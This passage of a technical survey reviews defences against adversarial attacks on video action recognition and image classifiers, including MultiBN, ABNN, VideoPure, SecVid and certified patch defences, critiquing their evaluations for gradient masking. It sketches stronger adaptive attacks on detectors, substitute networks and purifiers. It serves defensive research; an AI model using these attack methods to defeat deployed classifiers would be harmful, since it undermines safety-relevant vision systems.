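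MultiBN's advantage is much smaller on images. On CIFAR-10, its union accuracy was 36.9%, compared with 33.7% for MAX, and both MAX and AVG did better than MultiBN against SPA.

### The price of choosing automatically

When the detector, rather than a person, chooses the branches, accuracy falls by 12.7 points against AF, 7.0 against ROA and 6.7 against SPA, and union accuracy falls by 5.9 points. The hand-routed version shows how well the branches can work, but it couldn't be deployed as a defence because someone has to specify what kind of attack each clip contains.

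Accuracy on clean clips falls by 9.5 points, and choosing the wrong branch can't easily explain the whole drop. Even the least suitable branch of the hand-routed model classifies 79.0% of clean clips correctly, compared with 74.2% for the automatic version. Blending features from several branches may lower accuracy more than using any single branch. The two versions are also trained differently, and Lo and Patel don't report how often the detector is right, so the cause is unclear.

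### How new were AF and SPA?

Lo and Patel call MultiBN the first defence against "multiple and unforeseen adversarial videos". The two unforeseen attacks, AF and SPA, were absent from training, but each is closely related to an attack that was included. Lo and Patel had also already assigned both to groups of attacks, and the detector's classes and the network's branches follow those groups. The experiment therefore tests MultiBN only on new attacks from known groups.

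MultiBN didn't increase the carry-over to these attacks either. Training on ROA alone gave 54.0% against AF, and training on PGD alone gave 67.1% against SPA, both higher than MultiBN's scores. But MultiBN keeps much of this carry-over in a single model that covers both groups, whereas AVG loses most of the protection against AF.

The clean, PGD-trained and ROA-trained models from the cross-test, each used on its matching inputs, beat even the hand-routed MultiBN on everything except AF. Using them this way would require a method that always picks the right model. MultiBN's practical advantage over three separate networks is its smaller size, since it stores most of the weights only once.

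A stricter test would exclude a whole group of attacks from training. Testing on a flickering lamp would also be stricter, because no branch has trained on anything like it and the detector would still have to send the clip to one of the branches.

### What a wrong branch costs

Lo and Patel also tested each branch by itself. In the table, the attacker computes the attack through the same branch that then classifies the clip.

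| Branch | Clean | PGD | ROA | SPA | AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.7% | 21.3% | 13.5% | 23.8% | 5.9% |
| Lp-bounded | 79.0% | 46.4% | 7.7% | 60.4% | 1.9% |
| Physically realisable | 83.0% | 23.5% | 65.6% | 26.6% | 57.0% |

The wrong branch gives an AF clip almost no protection, with accuracy falling from 57.0% to 5.9% or 1.9%. An attacker who can control the detector therefore has a lot to gain. If wrong choices explained the whole drop from 57.0% to 44.3%, the detector would be sending about a quarter of the AF clips to the wrong branch.

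When the detector sends a clip to the wrong branch, accuracy falls less if the attacker did not plan the mistake. When the attacker computed AF through the physical branch, accuracy was 33.5% if the clip went to the Lp branch and 49.0% if it went to the clean branch. An attack designed for one branch works less well on another, even though the branches share nearly all their weights. Lo and Patel see this as protection against an attacker who doesn't know which branch will process the clip, but a white-box attacker can find out by running the detector.

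### Attacks on the choice of branch

To test this weakness, Lo and Patel designed an adaptive attack that tries to fool the classifier and the detector together:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ L(x+\delta,y)+\lambda L_{\det}(x+\delta,y_{\det}).$$

Here $y_{\det}$ is the correct input type and $\lambda$ is the weight on the detector's loss. The attack was strongest at $\lambda=0$, when it made no attempt to fool the detector. Accuracy rose as $\lambda$ moved away from zero in either direction, and Lo and Patel conclude that the adaptive attack fails to break MultiBN.

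The test shows only that adding the two losses doesn't work. The losses compete for the same optimisation steps, and the attacker can't choose which wrong branch to target. Based on the branch table, a better plan for AF may be to push the detector towards the Lp branch first, then optimise the action loss while holding the detector there. Lo and Patel didn't try this, and it might still fail because a border that the detector classifies as faint noise may be too weak to mislead the action classifier.

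Even at $\lambda=0$, the attack can in principle influence which branch is chosen, because its gradients pass through the detector. But when the detector is very confident, small changes barely move the weights, so the gradient does little to steer the attack towards another branch.

The random noise in Gumbel-Softmax is another problem for the evaluation. With only two branches and a detector that is 99% sure, the correct branch would receive less than 90% of the weight in one draw out of twelve. Lo and Patel don't state whether the noise stays on at test time. If it does, each gradient reflects one random draw, and a strong attack would average over many draws at every step. An attack with five steps and one draw per step could easily understate how vulnerable the model is.

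MultiBN was more robust than AVG at every number of attack steps that Lo and Patel tried, and it passed their checks for obfuscated gradients. These checks don't include an attack that averages over the noise.

### Outside tests of a similar defence

Gated batch normalisation, an image defence by Liu and colleagues, has a similar design, with four branches for clean images and L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. Each normalisation layer has its own small gate that weights the branches without random noise, instead of one detector for the whole network. Liu and colleagues argue that the gates are hard to fool all at once because different layers rely on different features. In their tests, attacks on the gates did not noticeably lower robustness.

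Their results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 are striking.

| Training | Clean | L1 attacks | L2 attacks | L∞ attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.2% | 17.9% | 50.3% | 42.1% | 17.8% |
| AVG | 80.6% | 44.9% | 59.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| MAX | 77.0% | 33.3% | 56.0% | 25.1% | 24.9% |
| MSD | 79.1% | 43.7% | 58.9% | 38.0% | 37.9% |
| Gated batch normalisation | 80.7% | 57.7% | 68.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

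In this comparison, MSD has higher union accuracy than AVG and MAX, so its failure on video doesn't mean the method is generally poor. The attacks are all norm-bounded, which is the setting MSD was built for.

The gated model also beats the L∞ specialist on L∞ attacks by almost eight points, which is unusual for a model that has to cover three attacks. Xie and colleagues later got a very different result when they retrained gated batch normalisation as a baseline in twelve settings, combining two other networks, three image datasets and two sets of attacks. Under a 100-step L∞ attack, the gated model's accuracy never exceeded 1.8%, although its training included L∞ attacks. Plain averaging scored between 3.6% and 39.4% in the same settings.

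This conflict doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. Xie and colleagues trained on a harder mixture that includes recolouring, and in some of their settings the gated model could barely classify clean images, so the training had failed. Liu and colleagues had also tested against AutoAttack and several black-box attacks, so weak attacks are not an obvious explanation for the original result. But the conflict is a good reason to test MultiBN independently, with long attacks, before relying on its figures.

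### Larger mixtures of attacks

Studies that train a model on several attacks often test it on the same ones. These tests measure how well the defence handles the range of attacks used in training, but not whether it works against others. The table lists the attacks each method's developers used for training and those they held out.

| Method | Input | Training attacks | Held out | Accuracy on the held-out attack |
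|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBN | video | PGD, ROA | SPA, AF | 53.7% and 44.3%; undefended 8.4% and 1.6% |
| Gated batch normalisation | images | two of L1, L2 and L∞ | the third norm | lower than with all three in training, but far above undefended |
| Adaptive sampling (Kinfu and Vidal) | video | patch, border and two attacks on selected frames | flicker | 53.1%; undefended 42.3% |
| Calibrated adversarial sampling, CAS | images | 21 attacks | none in the main test | – |
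| TaFD | images | seven attacks, or five | apparently none | – |

Of these held-out attacks, flicker is the least like those used in training, and it shows the smallest gain over the undefended model. But it was also a fairly weak attack, since the undefended model did much better against it than against the others.

Kinfu and Vidal run only one attack on each batch of training clips and choose it at random. They periodically adjust the odds so that attack $i$ has probability

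$$P(i)=\frac{\sum_n L(x_n+\delta_n^i,y_n)}{\sum_j\sum_n L(x_n+\delta_n^j,y_n)}.$$

One training rule picks the attacks that currently cause the highest loss more often. It can also choose between different limits for one attack. When it chose among PGD limits from 0 to 12/255, the model reached 16.0% accuracy at 15/255, a larger limit than any used in training. A model trained only at 8/255 reached 10.6%. Steadily raising the limit from 0 to 12/255 during training gave 17.2%, but lowering it from 12/255 to 0 gave only 5.4%, so the order of the attacks can matter as much as the choice of attacks.

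Kinfu and Vidal got their highest scores by adding a network that cleans each clip before classification. This version scored 58.1% on flicker and 81.9% to 86.6% on the four known attacks, but only 79.3% on clean clips, so it did better on the known attacks than on clean video. They acknowledge that when they tested the cleaning network separately against PGD, the attack didn't target that network. The same is probably true here, so these scores are little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows all of it.

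CAS, from the study that measured conflicts between attacks, also picks one attack at a time. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while still playing. Each attack $v$ has a reward $R_v$, which is high if recent training on that attack reduced its own loss and the losses under other attacks. Its score is

$$\tilde R_v=\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}},$$

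where $N_v$ counts how often the attack has come up and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the reward. The square root favours attacks that the method has rarely tried. CAS then picks attacks with probabilities proportional to their scores, multiplied by any importance weights that the user sets.

On CIFAR-10, CAS did only slightly better than choosing attacks at random with fixed odds, with a weighted average robust accuracy of 51.8% compared with 51.4%. AVG reached 51.5%. The standard deviation over five runs was about 0.4 points for both CAS and random choice, so the difference between them could be noise. The larger benefit of choosing one attack at a time was faster training. Either method took about 40 minutes, compared with 13 hours for AVG, which ran all 21 attacks at every step. This saving could matter even more for video, where attacks on whole clips take a lot of computation.

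Another experiment with CAS gives some indirect evidence on carry-over. Wang and colleagues added the image effects to training in groups of three and tested the model on all the groups each time. Results improved clearly on two groups once those groups were added to training. One contains kaleidoscope and the other prison bars, the image effects closest to solid objects in front of the scene. Training on these attacks seems to help against them more than training on a wide range of others. The paper reports only group averages, so the other effects in the two groups may account for part of the improvement.

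TaFD goes further than MultiBN in separating the attacks. It groups them by their frequency patterns, since Lp noise consists mostly of fine detail and recolouring mostly of broad, smooth changes. A small classifier then assigns each image to one of six attack groups, each with its own convolution filters at several points in the network. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, TaFD averaged 31.9% accuracy over seven attacks, against 25.6% for plain averaging. It reached 26.0% without the routing and 29.4% with routing but without the frequency step, so both parts contribute. With the same network on Tiny-ImageNet, another method did better, reaching 14.1% against TaFD's 12.2%.

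Xie and colleagues attacked the routing with a weighted sum of losses, as Lo and Patel had done. Their L∞ attack sent nearly all images to the wrong group, yet robust accuracy did not fall. They suggest that when an attack imitates another group, that group's filters can resist it more easily. But adding the routing term to the loss also made a lightness attack less effective, even though it hardly changed which group the images were sent to. The combined loss therefore weakens the attack in itself, so this test may miss a better attack on the routing, and the test on MultiBN may too.

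## Video defences trained without attack examples

Models trained on attacked clips mostly resist the attacks used in training and similar ones. A defence that trains only on clean video can't overfit to an attack, because every attack is new to it. Its designers may still assume that attacks take a particular form, such as faint noise. Three such defences exist for action recognition. ABNN corrects feature statistics inside the classifier, while VideoPure and SecVid clean the clip before the classifier sees it.

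### Feature statistics from a second network

Lo and Patel's adaptive batch normalisation network (ABNN, 2024) starts from the same observation as their earlier MultiBN, that attacks shift the means and variances of a network's features. ABNN replaces the shifted values with those of a second, substitute network. For video, Lo and Patel trained a 3D ResNet-18 on Kinetics-400 as the substitute and then froze it. Every clip runs through both networks, and the classifier, a 3D ResNeXt-101, trains only on clean UCF-101 clips.

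Let $z_t$ be the features of one channel in the classifier and $z_s$ those in the substitute. The new normalisation layer computes

$$z_t'=\gamma_s\left[\sigma(z_s)\,\frac{z_t-\mu(z_t)}{\sigma(z_t)}+\mu(z_s)\right]+\beta_s.$$

The fraction removes the classifier's mean $\mu(z_t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(z_t)$. The layer then applies the substitute's mean and standard deviation, followed by a scale $\gamma_s$ and a shift $\beta_s$ that a learned encoder computes from $z_s$.

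Suppose an attack moves a channel's mean from 0 to 3 and its standard deviation from 1 to 2. If the substitute's values are still 0 and 1, the layer restores both. But it can't restore the pattern of the features. An attack that moves the strongest activations from a person's hands to the background may leave the mean and standard deviation unchanged, in which case ABNN would not correct it.

The earlier results for PGD-trained OUDefend come from Lo and Patel's comparison with ABNN on UCF-101. The attacks ran for five steps, and the attacker had full knowledge of each defence. The ROA rectangle covered 10% of the frame.

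| Defence | Clean | PGD, limit 1/255 | ROA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| OUDefend | 62.0% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| ABNN | 68.3% | 43.4% | 24.4% |

ABNN is more robust than OUDefend to ROA, which neither defence trained on, and Lo and Patel estimate that it needs an eighth of the training computation. But its protection is weak. A 3D ResNeXt-101 trained on ROA had 69.0% accuracy against a somewhat smaller rectangle in the earlier cross-test. The PGD limit here is also only a quarter of the one in that test. ABNN lowers clean accuracy on video by almost 25 points, although it never trains on an attack. On CIFAR-10 images it lowers clean accuracy by only 5.9 points, but its accuracy under PGD is 31.5%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary adversarial training.

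### What OUDefend adds to adversarial training

OUDefend cleans its features with a two-branch block. One branch enlarges the feature maps to preserve fine detail, and the other shrinks them to gather information from a wider area.

*Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (Lo, Valanarasu and Patel, 2020) reports 42.0% accuracy under ROA and 81.8% under AF. Each figure comes from a model trained on that same attack, so neither is evidence that the defence works against attacks it was not trained on. Adding the paper's defence block to adversarial training raised average accuracy over six attacks only from 48.0% to 49.5%.

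The pictures of the network's features are more informative. In the model trained on AF, activations along the border were almost zero, which supports the earlier guess that AF training teaches a model to ignore the border. The pictures cover only three frames of one video, so the test of moving the attacked band inwards would still be useful.

### Does the substitute stay clean?

ABNN works only if the substitute's statistics remain close to their clean values during an attack. Lo and Patel don't measure these statistics, but claim that they are "relatively unaffected even under white-box attacks" because the attack concentrates on the classifier and the substitute was trained on different data.

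Different training data would make it harder for an attacker to transfer an attack to a substitute they can't see. A white-box attacker doesn't need transfer because they can compute gradients through both networks. The attack can then change the substitute's statistics whenever this raises the loss. There is little reason to expect the substitute to resist faint changes, since it has had no adversarial training. The ROA rectangle also appears in the input to both networks.

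A direct check would be to record the substitute's statistics on a clean clip, attack the clip, and then classify the attacked version with the recorded statistics. If accuracy hardly rises, the substitute was clean enough. If it rises a lot, the substitute is a weak point. An attacker could also target the substitute explicitly:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\sum_l\|\mu_l(x+\delta)-\mu_l(x)\|_2^2,$$

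where $\mu_l$ contains the substitute's channel means at layer $l$. As the tests on MultiBN's detector showed, adding two losses can weaken an attack, so the attacker should also try shifting the statistics first and attacking the classifier afterwards.

Lo and Patel point out that ABNN is differentiable throughout and conclude that it doesn't obfuscate gradients. Differentiability removes one cause of obfuscated gradients, but gradients can still vanish in a deep network, and five attack steps are too few to rule that out.

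### VideoPure

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from pictures or video a little at a time. Given pure noise, it can generate something new. Purification gives it a suspect input instead, with enough added noise to drown the attack, and then removes all the noise. DiffPure, the best-known version for images, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an input $x$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

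As the noise level $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0. A higher level hides more of the attack but also more of the content.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, adapted the idea to action recognition, using a publicly available video generator called ModelScope. VideoPure processes a clip in four stages:

1. An encoder compresses each frame to an eighth of its height and width.
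2. Temporal inversion adds noise that the diffusion model predicts, so that the content is easier to recover than after random noise. Ordinary inversion recovers the attack as well, so VideoPure predicts noise for the first frame and copies it to all the others.
3. The model removes the noise in six steps, each of which also gives an estimate of the finished clip. Guided optimisation pushes each estimate away from the original input while keeping neighbouring frames consistent with the estimated motion.
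4. The classifier labels seven estimates of the clip, and the most common label wins.

Neither the purifier nor the classifier is trained on attacks. But Jiang and colleagues used results under PGD to choose the number of steps and the guidance strength, so known attacks still influenced the design.

The VideoPure paper tested its defence on 101 clips from UCF-101, one per class, all of which both of its classifiers already labelled correctly. Undefended clean accuracy is therefore 100%, and the results aren't comparable with those on a full test set. The attacks had an L∞ limit of 4/255. One of them, the temporal translation attack (TT), combines gradients computed on copies of the clip whose frames have been rearranged.

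An adaptive attack on a purifier needs a gradient computed through the purifier. BPDA, the usual shortcut, runs the purifier normally but treats its output as equal to its input when computing the gradient. EOT averages the gradient over several random runs. The attack in *DiffAttack* (2023) computes the gradient in segments to save memory and adds a loss on the purifier's intermediate results.

The table gives robust accuracy for one classifier, the Non-local network. "DiffPure" is a version that uses the same video generator.

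| Attack | Designed with knowledge of the defence? | No defence | DiffPure | VideoPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | no | 8.9% | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| PGD with BPDA | yes | – | 72.3% | 100% |
| TT | no | 11.8% | 72.3% | 55.4% |
| TT with BPDA | yes | – | 62.4% | 80.2% |
| EOT with BPDA | yes | – | 39.6% | 97.0% |
| PGD with DiffAttack | yes | – | 65.4% | 89.1% |

### Attacks that do worse with more knowledge

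The adaptive versions of PGD and TT, which were designed with knowledge of VideoPure, were less effective against it than the plain versions. An attacker who knows the defence can still run the plain attack under the same limit, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as effective as the plain one. These adaptive versions must therefore have missed harmful inputs that the plain versions found, which suggests gradient masking.

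VideoPure's 100% accuracy under adaptive PGD is even stranger, because its accuracy on clean clips is only 96.0%, or 97 of 101. The attack is meant to cause errors, yet VideoPure correctly classified all four of the clips under attack that it had misclassified when they were clean.

Raising the limit from 4/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy under plain PGD from 94.1% to 73.3%, but accuracy under adaptive PGD stayed at 100%. Athalye and colleagues list a larger budget that doesn't help the attacker among the warning signs of masking. Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the defence one at a time, and those results make masking look even more likely.

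| Version | Clean | Plain PGD | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 98.0% | 36.6% | 13.9% |
| Temporal inversion | 97.0% | 94.1% | 39.6% |
| Temporal inversion and voting | 97.0% | 95.1% | 69.3% |
| Temporal inversion and guided optimisation | 89.1% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| All three | 96.0% | 94.1% | 100% |

Temporal inversion provides nearly all the protection against plain PGD. Adding guided optimisation lowers accuracy on clean clips and under plain PGD but raises it by 59 points under adaptive PGD, probably because guidance makes the attacker's gradient unreliable. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a purpose of the design. Guidance is intended to make gradients hard to estimate, and voting is intended to trap the attack in a local optimum. A broken attack would also produce the flat loss curve under attack that they see as a success.

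*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA does badly against diffusion purifiers. Filters and JPEG compression return something close to their input, so BPDA can treat them as leaving the input unchanged and still get a useful gradient. Diffusion purifiers change even clean inputs considerably, so this approximation fits them poorly. The mismatch is probably worse in VideoPure, whose guidance is designed to push the output away from the input.

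The EOT test adds almost no information beyond PGD with BPDA, because EOT averages over a defence's randomness and VideoPure uses none. The results of the two tests are within three points of each other in all four combinations of classifier and dataset.

### The lowest figure

A successful attack shows that a harmful input exists within the limit, even if other attacks fail. True robust accuracy on these clips is therefore at most 55.4%, the lowest figure in the table. It may be far lower, since TT made no use of the defence and ran for only ten steps. With 101 clips, the sampling error is about ten points either way.

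Jiang and colleagues emphasise the 85.9% average over all six attacks, including those that failed. In the other three combinations of classifier and dataset, the lowest accuracies were between 61.0% and 66.0%. In one of these, the SlowFast classifier on UCF-101, DiffAttack reduced accuracy to 63.4%, while PGD with BPDA left it at 90.1%. An attacker with a better gradient can therefore find attacks that BPDA misses.

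DiffPure's lowest figure on the Non-local network was 39.6%, but this doesn't prove VideoPure is more robust. EOT was effective against DiffPure's randomness, but nobody has found an equally suitable attack on VideoPure. AutoAttack left VideoPure with 73.3% accuracy and DiffPure with 26.7%. That test used only 30 clips because one part of the attack took more than ten hours per video.

Every attack used to test VideoPure could change the whole frame under an L∞ or L2 limit. None used a patch, so there is no evidence about how VideoPure handles a sticker or a border.

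### Stronger tests of diffusion purification on images

Researchers have been attacking purifiers for still images for longer than those for video, and measured robust accuracy has fallen with almost every improvement in the attacks. DiffPure's original robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6%, under an L∞ limit of 8/255. *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.8% after computing the full gradient and averaging it over many random runs. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) measured 24.1% for another purifier, GDMP, more than 51 points below its reported accuracy under BPDA.

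In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) tested how much of the remaining robustness came from chance by letting the attack use the same random draws as the final test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%, while EOT had lowered it only to 59.3%. On ImageNet, accuracy under BPDA fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

A real attacker usually can't know the next random draw, so 23.7% isn't the expected accuracy of a deployed system. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new draw each time. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) therefore counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to a wrong answer. They also corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations, and robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

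VideoPure has no random draws, so the attacker and the defender always run the same calculation, and the fixed-randomness test is the natural one for it. In that test on CIFAR-10, a purifier using DDIM, the same type of denoising as VideoPure, kept 10.9% accuracy at the noise level where the random version kept 23.7%. This result is a poor guide to the exact figure for video, because CIFAR-10 images are small and the perturbation limit was larger, but it shows that a deterministic purifier offers little protection once the attacker has a good gradient.

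The attack with DiffAttack comes closest to such a test of VideoPure, but Kassis and colleagues found that DiffAttack's extra losses weakened attacks on images. They also found that earlier attacks on guided purifiers left out the part of the gradient that runs through the guidance. VideoPure's guidance depends on the input in a similar way, and it is unclear whether Jiang and colleagues included that part. A fair test would include the gradient through the guidance, use the ordinary classification loss, and run for hundreds of steps.

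Kassis and colleagues found that a majority vote over independent random purifications gave partial robustness to norm-bounded attacks. When they switched to low-frequency changes, which alter neighbouring pixels together, robustness fell to about 0% even with the vote.

### SecVid

SecVid borrows from compressive sensing, a way of recovering a signal from far fewer measurements than it has values. If $x$ is the signal and $\Phi$ the measuring process, the measurements are $y=\Phi x$. Many signals can produce the same measurements, so the method assumes that $x=\Psi S$ for a known transform $\Psi$ and a code $S$ that is mostly zeros. It then chooses

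$$\min_S \|S\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad y=\Phi\Psi S.$$

Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, replace this optimisation with trained networks. One network turns each frame into a sparse code with four times as many channels as the frame. SecVid then replaces each vector $s$ in the code with the nearest of 1,024 stored vectors:

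$$Q(s)=\arg\min_{c\in\{c_1,\dots,c_{1024}\}}\|s-c\|_2.$$

A second network rebuilds the frame from the replaced vectors. Both networks train on clean video, with losses that reward accurate reconstruction, smooth motion and sparse codes. If an attack moves a vector only slightly, the nearest stored vector often stays the same, which removes the change. A change large enough to make another stored vector the nearest still affects the rebuilt frame, though in a different form.

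Clean accuracy on UCF-101 fell slightly, from 78.3% to 73.7% for the C3D classifier and from 87.6% to 85.2% for I3D. SecVid needed far less computing time than DiffPure.

The main tests used 3,911 attacked clips and five attacks:

- untargeted and targeted StyleFool, which changes a clip's colours and textures and then adds optimised noise;
- untargeted and targeted Geo-Trap, which estimates gradients by querying the classifier;
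- untargeted U3D, which applies one computer-generated noise pattern to many clips.

SecVid restored the correct label on 79.2% to 100% of the clips, depending on the attack, classifier and dataset, while DiffPure restored 53.6% to 71.3%. Song and colleagues included only clips that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked, so these figures aren't robust accuracies. For untargeted StyleFool against I3D on HMDB-51, the paper reports 83.0% for SecVid in its main results but 100% in two later tables with the same settings.

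All five attacks targeted the classifier without SecVid. Song and colleagues argue that SecVid would resist white-box attacks in the same way, but they don't test any. Such tests are essential because the replacement step's gradient is zero almost everywhere, and BPDA is an obvious way round this.

Some other defences lost most of their accuracy when the attack was adapted to them, so leaving out this test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, accuracy with random frame shuffling was 84.1% under plain PGD but 12.9% under adaptive PGD. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies images on web pages read by AI agents, accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40.0% to 8.3% when the attack took the compression into account. On video, Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier pair of spatial and temporal defences because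 they were tested only against black-box attacks.

Song and colleagues tested SecVid against a patch covering 5% of each frame, using 75 clips for each combination of classifier and dataset. SecVid restored the correct label on 72.0% to 89.3% of them. They call the attack adaptive because it targets SecVid's sparse transformation, but they describe the patch as random noise and don't mention a gradient through SecVid. Changing few pixels doesn't make a patch an attack on the sparse code. Lo and Patel's ROA test of ABNN is therefore the only test of these three defences in which the attacker optimised a patch with full knowledge of the defence.

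### Why a visible object is harder to remove

Diffusion purification needs noise strong enough to hide the attack but weak enough to preserve the content. This works for faint pixel noise but fails for patches, because the added noise mostly averages out over a patch. At an illustrative noise level of $\bar\alpha=0.9$, with colours running from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 at each pixel. The standard deviation of its average over a 30 × 30 block is 30 times smaller, about 0.011.

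| Change to the picture | Size relative to the noise at one pixel | Size relative to the noise, averaged over the block |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255, up and down equally often | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4/255, all in one direction | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| Black block turned white | 6 | 180 |

The noise easily hides the first change. It hides the second at any one pixel but not over the whole block, which may partly explain why low-frequency attacks do so well. The third, a white block, stands out everywhere, and enough noise to hide it would also hide a person's hands and whatever they are holding. VideoPure adds noise to compressed frames, so the numbers would differ, but the same trade-off applies.

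The diffusion model then has to infer what the noisy picture shows. It was trained on ordinary video, which contains stickers, logos, posters and patterned cups. A colourful patch may look like normal content, which a good generative model should preserve. Yuezhang and Wei found that diffusion models shrink changes that make an image look unnatural but largely preserve changes from one natural image to another. They also found that purification doesn't restore the original image. On CIFAR-10, it increased the average L2 distance from the clean image from about 1.1 to 3.6.

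Purification may leave a patch visible but alter the fine pattern that misled the classifier, so that the patch loses its effect. This could be why DiffPure restored the label on about two-thirds of the patched clips in Song and colleagues' test. An attacker who expects purification can use a coarser pattern. The adversarial face masks described earlier needed only a 16 × 8 grid of colours.

VideoPure's emphasis on consistent motion may help an attack that uses a printed texture, because the texture moves consistently with its object. Smoothing over time might weaken ROA's changing pattern. A flickering lamp shifts the colour of the whole frame, so added noise won't hide the shift, but smoothing between frames might reduce it. Nobody appears to have tested any of these cases on VideoPure or SecVid.

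SecVid has a similar difficulty. Its reconstruction network learns to reproduce whatever is in the frame, and a bright patch can move the code so far that its nearest stored vector changes. Song and colleagues state that they designed SecVid for changes people can't see. A defence against visible objects may have to discard part of the picture instead of cleaning it, as certified masking defences do.

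## Certified defences against patches

Almost every robustness figure so far comes from running attacks, so a stronger attack could lower it. A certificate avoids this problem. It is a proof, for one defended model $D$ and one input $x$ with label $y$, that

$$D(x')=y\quad\text{for every } x'\in\mathcal A(x),$$

where $\mathcal A(x)$ contains everything the attacker may turn $x$ into. As *PatchGuard* (2020) points out, such a result holds for any attack in the set, however the attacker finds it. A certificate therefore covers patterns that nobody has designed yet, provided they lie inside the set, and promises nothing about changes outside it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

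*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) proposed the first certified patch defence after finding that simple white-box attacks broke most defences that clean the image before classifying it. The method needs a great deal of compute for training and works only for small networks and images. Later defences limited each internal feature to a small part of the image, which kept clean accuracy on ImageNet to about 55%. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removed this restriction by masking pixels before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

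### Masks for every position

PatchCleanser assumes that the attacker adds one square patch, anywhere in the image and in any colours. The defender has to assume a maximum size. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch up to $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions in each direction, the spacing $s$ and mask width $m$ are

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1.$$

A 32 × 32 patch covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image. With six mask positions in each direction, the formulas give a spacing of 33 pixels and a mask width of 64 pixels. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, which makes 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image. For example, a patch that spans columns 50 to 81 fits under a mask that spans columns 33 to 96. At least one mask fully covers the patch wherever it is placed, and the attacked and clean images are identical once that mask is applied to both.

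The defender doesn't know which mask that is. Xiang and colleagues illustrate their solution with a photograph of a dog and a patch that makes the classifier see a cat. With invented counts, it works like this:

1. The classifier labels all 36 masked copies. It labels 34 "cat", one "fox" and one "dog". On a clean photograph, it would normally label all 36 "dog", and the defence would return that label at once.
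2. The defence tests each minority label. It keeps the mask that gave "fox" and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. One of these hides the patch, and the label changes to "dog". Because the labels disagree, the defence rejects "fox".
3. It does the same with the mask that gave "dog". That mask already hides the patch, so the second mask only removes more of a clean photograph. All 36 labels are "dog", and the defence returns "dog".

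If no minority label passes, the defence returns the majority label. A simple majority vote would have returned "cat".

### The proof

An image earns a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks:

$$f(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y\quad\text{for all } i,j.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and each mask $m_i$ is 0 on the pixels it hides and 1 elsewhere. With 36 masks there are 630 different pairs and 36 single masks, so certification takes 666 predictions. If they are all correct, no patch of the assumed size can cause an error:

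- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label.
- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct label.
- The defence can't fall back on a wrong majority. The mask that hides the patch would then give the correct label as a minority label, and that label would pass the second round.

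The check needs a clean image and its true label, so it can measure robustness on a test set but can't certify predictions on new photographs once the model is in use.

### Certified accuracy

Xiang and colleagues' best model, a vision transformer, is 84.8% accurate on ImageNet without the defence. The masks in each row below match the attacks in that row.

| Attacks covered | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
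|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| One square, 64 × 64 (8%) | above 80% | 46.1% |
| One square, 112 × 112 (25%) | above 80% | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 85.4% | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The last two rows come from 500 images. The model certified 68.2% of them against a single 1% square and 63.2% against a single 2% square. The best earlier defence certified 26.0% against the 2% square.

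Certification also depends on what the classifier has to recognise. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic signs with normally trained classifiers. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so a 30 sign looks like an 80 sign. Training the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points. An action recognition model could have the same difficulty when a mask hides the hands.

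The highest recent claim on ImageNet is 75.5% against a 2% patch, from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). CertMask uses one round of masks that together cover every patch position six times. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

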